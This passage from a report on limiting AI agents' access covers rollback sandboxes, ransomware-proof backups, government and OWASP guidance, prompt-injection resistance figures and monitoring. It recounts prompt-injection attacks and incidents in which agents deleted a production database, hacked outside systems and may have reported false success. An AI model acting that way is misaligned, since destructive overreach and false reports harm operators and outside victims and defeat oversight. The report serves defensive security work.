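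| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive, if the user turns this on | Destructive commands it doesn't recognise |
| Fault-tolerant sandboxing | A copy of the agent's files | Before commands that may change something | Harmful commands that run without an error |
| YoloFS | File changes, held until the user accepts them | During the whole session | Changes the user wrongly accepts |
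| DeltaBox | All files and running programs in a sandbox | Between the agent's actions | Anything outside the sandbox |

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that restores the saved copy if a command reports an error and otherwise discards it. This works well for a failed installation but badly for ransomware, because a program that encrypts every file as intended reports no error.

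Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area, whether or not the command that made them succeeds, and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes. Ransomware run by the agent should therefore encrypt only the held versions, unless it can get around the file system. YoloFS also takes snapshots, so the agent can see what each command changed and undo it.

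Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, so only the user's final review could have caught them. A user who accepts a thousand changed files without looking loses most of the protection. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often. The researchers call the slowdown in reading and writing files negligible.

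*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) also saves the memory of running programs. If a system restores only the files, a program that is still running may have old file contents in its memory and act on them. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts a new one on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program and goes back by starting a new copy from the frozen one.

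DeltaBox takes about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it does while the agent waits for its model, and about 2 milliseconds on average to roll back. In the same tests, E2B, a commercial sandbox that saves a whole virtual machine, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to roll back. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and go back when one fails, and they didn't test it against malware. Restoring memory could be a disadvantage after an attack, because a checkpoint taken after the infection contains the running malware.

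None of these systems can recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a request to another company's server. Restoring an agent can also cause a new mistake. If a user restores it to a point before it paid a bill, its history no longer shows the payment, and it may pay again. Zhong and colleagues point out that a leaked credential can't be "unread" either. Of the cases they studied with known outcomes, 40% involved unrecoverable losses.

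### Backups that no agent credential can delete

Versioned storage keeps the old version of a file whenever a program changes or deletes it. If ransomware encrypts the file, the owner can restore the version from before the attack. This works only if the attacker can't delete the old versions. If the storage keeps only a fixed number of versions, ransomware can also change each file repeatedly until the storage discards the good version. Keeping every version for a set number of days avoids this but needs more space.

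Some ransomware can delete the copies used to restore data. Help Net Security reports that a sample of the Qilin ransomware could delete Shadow Copies, the snapshots built into Windows, before encrypting anything. A program used by the INC group can also delete snapshots. LockBit 5.0 can shut down virtual machines to encrypt their files, and those machines may include ones a company needs to restore its data.

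A company needs at least one backup that neither the agent nor any credential within its reach can delete. The company can keep the backup in a separate account and use a backup program that collects the data itself, so that the agent's machine holds no key to the account. The storage service can also refuse all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days, even from an administrator. The company then has to pay for 30 days of copies and can't remove anything early, including personal data that a customer wants erased. The period must be longer than it takes to notice the damage.

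Railway's 48-hour delay is useful but short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the two cases are very different, because the provider's snapshot is meant for the loss of a whole volume.

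Railway offers point-in-time recovery for damage inside a database. It continuously archives changes, so the owner can restore the database to the minute before a mistake instead of to the last nightly backup. Restoring one of Railway's ordinary backups removes all newer backups, so an owner who picks too early a date may lose better copies.

The same limits work differently against a mistake and an attack:

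| Limit | The mistake at PocketOS | Ransomware with the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only manage web addresses | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| 48-hour delay on deletions | Lets the owner cancel | Lets the owner cancel, unless the attacker waits for a weekend |
| Cap on file changes | No help, as there was one request | Slows encryption but doesn't stop a volume's deletion |
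| Separate, locked backup | Restores the data | Restores the data but can't undo theft |

An agent that makes a mistake has no reason to hide it or attack the backups, so a delay or a separate copy is usually enough to protect the data. An attacker may look for both safeguards, so limits designed only for mistakes may fail against an attack. Limits designed for attackers also cover most mistakes.

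Before restarting an agent, the company has to make sure the same thing can't happen again. The October practices recommend rebuilding its software from verified copies and checking that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. They also suggest replaying the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

### Victims outside the organisation

An agent can also damage someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The victim can't shut the agent down, read its logs or use the operator's backups to restore the damaged data. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the October practices for leaving such victims dangerously exposed.

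Under the practices, operators should set up a channel for outside reports, notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. But these steps are voluntary for the company that ran the agent. A victim that hears nothing has to discover the break-in, preserve the evidence and work out which credentials to replace without knowing that an agent was responsible.

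Operators often take a long time to publicly disclose harm done by their agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents collected by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause. Some victims may have received a private warning sooner. For those that didn't, a stolen password could have stayed in use for more than two months, and many companies would no longer have had a backup from before the break-in.

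## How much access agencies and critics say agents should have

If a company can't count on noticing an attack in time or undoing the harm, it has to decide beforehand what its agents may access. The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's national cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

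The six agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, they suggest first checking whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the work is worth doing.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies describe five kinds of risk and illustrate each with an invented case:

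- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. A purchasing agent can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts, so an attacker who compromises one minor tool it relies on can approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up. A customer-support system checks permissions only when it starts, and an attacker who takes over an add-on keeps using the old approvals.
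- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something harmful that its permissions allow. An employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the others trust what it passes on.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which of them caused a wrong payment.

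Access limits help most with the first three. The update agent could delete the logs only because it could write almost anywhere on the company's computers. Limits help less with accountability, which depends on good records.

It isn't clear whether the agencies intend to restrict agents to low-risk tasks permanently. In the introduction they say organisations should "only" use agents for such tasks, but in the conclusion they describe these tasks as a starting point. They also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and they explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. TechInformed interprets the guidance as advice to start with low-risk work and expand later, which fits the whole document better than a permanent ban.

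The agencies recommend continuous evaluation but don't set a threshold for moving an agent to the next phase of access. A few months without an accident is decent evidence that an agent avoids ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that it can resist attacks, because it may not have faced a capable attacker yet.

Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A company would, for example, accept a slower agent if that made its actions easier to undo. The agencies also want a person to approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Their examples are system resets, deleting critical records and outgoing network connections. Approving every outgoing connection would be hard, since a coding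 agent may make dozens in an hour and its user would soon stop reading the requests. A list of approved addresses, with a person deciding only on new ones, would serve the same purpose.

The guidance contains dozens of recommendations, but it doesn't rank them or estimate what they cost. A small company that can afford only a few has to work out for itself which matter most.

### Least agency

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, considers agents' access in terms of their autonomy. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the organisation's list of ten risks for agents, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and abused credentials. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP based the list on real incidents from 2025. In one, attackers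 compromised Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations.

OWASP introduced the principle of "least agency" with the list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege restricts what an agent can access, while least agency also restricts how much it can decide alone. For example, two agents might have identical permissions, including permission to send email from a company account, but one sends replies on its own and the other only drafts them for an employee to send. A malicious email can do far more harm through the first agent.

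Least agency also means not using an agent where none is needed, which matches the six agencies' advice on repetitive work. The principle is sound but imprecise, because a company still has to decide how much autonomy a task needs. An employee who wants the task done quickly will usually think it needs more autonomy than a security officer would.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

How strict the limits should be depends partly on whether developers will eventually fix prompt injection. If they do, today's limits could be temporary.

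David C, whose argument for the UK's NCSC appeared earlier, thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the risk left after careful design. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. As an example of a good design rule, he cites a suggestion from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading emails from strangers would then have no privileged tools. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Conflux, the permission system described earlier, applies much the same idea to everyone who influenced an action.

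The main developers don't claim to have a complete fix for prompt injection either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to find new attacks against its browser agent. One attack was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it introduced Claude Opus 4.5. WorkOS quotes Anthropic's November 2025 figure for that model, a 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment, and its warning that no browser agent is immune.

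Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from a test by Gray Swan, the company behind the contest described earlier. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Both 15-attempt rates are lower than the approximately 3% and 38% expected if attempts were independent, so some test cases probably resist repeated attempts.

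The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result from Anthropic's own tests. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two extra safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and a determined attacker would look for scenarios that differ from the test.

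TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed against about 0.05% of the attacks that an OpenAI testing system sent directly through chat, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they would for a working agent.

Schneier on Security concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper cited to support the impossibility claim concerns a different attack, and that models built differently might separate trusted from untrusted text. The reader may be right, but a company setting permissions now has to set them for current models.

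OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a person in the same job would have. When an agent in one of OpenAI's own products is about to send private information to a third party, the product asks the user or blocks the action.

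The Decoder had already objected that an earlier version of the comparison shifts responsibility to users for a technical flaw that OpenAI should fix. It considers agents hard to justify for banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains. ASD's ACSC and its partners raise a more practical doubt, that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. A refund cap works because a worker handles one customer at a time and may grow suspicious after hearing ten similar stories. An agent can handle a thousand customers at once, and the same lie may work on every copy of it. The comparison is good for finding the minimum controls, but a company also needs to cap the total across all its agents.

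### What each source recommends

The table compares the advice for six kinds of access. A blank cell means the source has no specific advice on that kind. OWASP has no column because least agency applies equally to every row. The OpenAI column combines the company's advice to users with the safeguards it describes in its own products.

| Access | ASD's ACSC and partners | David C | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
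| Reading public data | Consider how far each source can be trusted | Drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text | Stay logged out of accounts the task doesn't need |
| Reading private data | No broad access to sensitive data | No privileged tools while reading strangers' emails | Log in only to the sites the task needs; ask or block before private data goes to a third party |
| Reversible changes | Low-risk tasks only, with a way to undo them | | |
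| Irreversible changes | A person approves high-impact actions first | | The user confirms actions such as purchases and emails |
| Running code | Approved tools only, with a sandbox where needed | | Run apps the agent makes in a sandbox that detects unexpected connections |
| Controlling backups or accounts | Agents can't change their own privileges; temporary credentials for privileged actions | | |

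The bottom row has the least advice, although ransomware groups target both backups and administrator accounts. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs, and a company could easily extend that rule to backups.

The agencies' preference for reversible actions also needs care when applied to the second row. An agent that reads a file can leak its contents, and nobody can reverse a leak, even though reading the file changes nothing. A company that sorts permissions by reversibility should therefore treat reading private data as irreversible whenever the agent has an outside connection.

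### What the law requires

None of this advice is binding, and NIST's identity tenets and the October incident practices are also voluntary. No U.S. federal law seems to set access limits specifically for AI agents.

General laws can still apply to AI agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires them to limit access to their data and systems to what legitimate and approved work needs. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers access in general, so a bank that gave an agent an administrator's login for convenience would have trouble justifying it.

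The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight and protection against tampering for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or lending. It doesn't list what an agent may read or change. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. Most office and coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk class.

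A company can also be liable for what its agent does without any law about agents. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Evgeny Zaretskov of the software company SOFTSWISS says accountability stays with the organisation, which chose the system and decided what authority to give it. David Soto, head of security at the security company Trellix, wants governments to spell out how existing rules apply to agents. He describes their current efforts as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

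### The cost of strict limits

People who favour broader access make two main arguments. One is that limits remove much of an agent's usefulness. The tests described earlier partly support this. Limits reduced the number of completed tasks by anywhere from very little to about half, depending on the design and the kind of work.

The other argument is that employees will get around strict limits by using tools the company hasn't approved. O'Reilly's opinion piece cites a 2026 Verizon report, which found that the share of employees using unapproved AI tools had tripled to 45%. In a Saviynt survey, 75% of security chiefs had found unapproved AI tools running in their companies' live systems. TechInformed reports that a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about.

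These figures show that unapproved use is common, but they don't show that strict limits cause it. Employees may use a familiar tool because the company offers no approved one, or because they didn't know it needed approval. Verizon's figure also covers AI tools in general, and asking a chatbot to improve a paragraph poses a different risk from connecting an agent to the customer database. To test the argument, a survey would have to compare unapproved use in companies with strict and loose rules.

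Still, the argument is plausible enough to affect how a company sets its limits. If it bans coding agents, a developer may run one on a personal laptop with a copied key, no sandbox and no monitoring. An approved agent that can edit only one project and install only packages from a list would be safer, even though it has more access than the ban allows. The company should judge a limit by what employees do under it, as well as by what the approved agent can reach.

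In a 2026 survey by Delinea, again cited by O'Reilly, 74% of organisations said software identities and AI agents need permanent access to keep services running. But 59% said they had no workable alternative, and a January survey of 500 US security practitioners by CyberArk found that only 1% had fully introduced access that is granted when needed and then expires. Most respondents therefore have little experience of the alternative, and their answers may reflect the tools they have more than what agents need.

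Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell security products or services and benefit if the problem looks large. Delinea and CyberArk, for example, sell software for managing access. The surveys are fair evidence that companies have poor records of their agents, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Wider adoption of agents may put more pressure on limits to their access. The research firm Gartner predicted that up to 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, compared with less than 5% in 2025, according to TechInformed. The words "up to" make this forecast hard to prove wrong.

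### Whether monitoring can replace limits

A company that gives its agents broad access has to rely on noticing when something goes wrong. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, part of a company that sells network security, told a US government technology conference in October that an agent can't be expected to protect itself. MeriTalk reports that he recommended a gateway outside the model to monitor what goes in and out, and a "kill switch" that the responsible employees can use. He also wants each agent in a group to have only the privileges it needs for its part of the work, so even he treats monitoring as an addition to limits on access.

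Monitoring can easily be too slow. The PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can watch them. Agents' logs may also be so long and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find. An automatic monitor can react faster than a person, but it has to recognise a harmful request before the harness carries it out. A monitor that does this works much like an access limit.

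Many companies don't monitor their agents well. ITPro reports that it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. Monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of this kind, according to ITPro. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, thinks the risk is much higher when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away than when they chat with it. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber adds that an agent may afterwards report that everything went fine.

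Monitoring works better against slow attacks, such as the nine-day 3AM ransomware intrusion. It also helps with reversible actions, since a company can still restore a file if the alert comes an hour later.

Chris Harris of the security company DTEX told IT Brew that companies have to accept some risk, because otherwise people who want to harm them will get ahead. That is a fair reason to use agents, but not to give one agent every permission it might need. A company can let an agent work freely on public information or inside a sandbox with no secrets, where monitoring and backups can deal with most mistakes. The case for broad access is much weaker when an agent can make payments, read confidential data while connected to the outside, or change anything that controls accounts or backups, because a late alarm is of little use in those cases.
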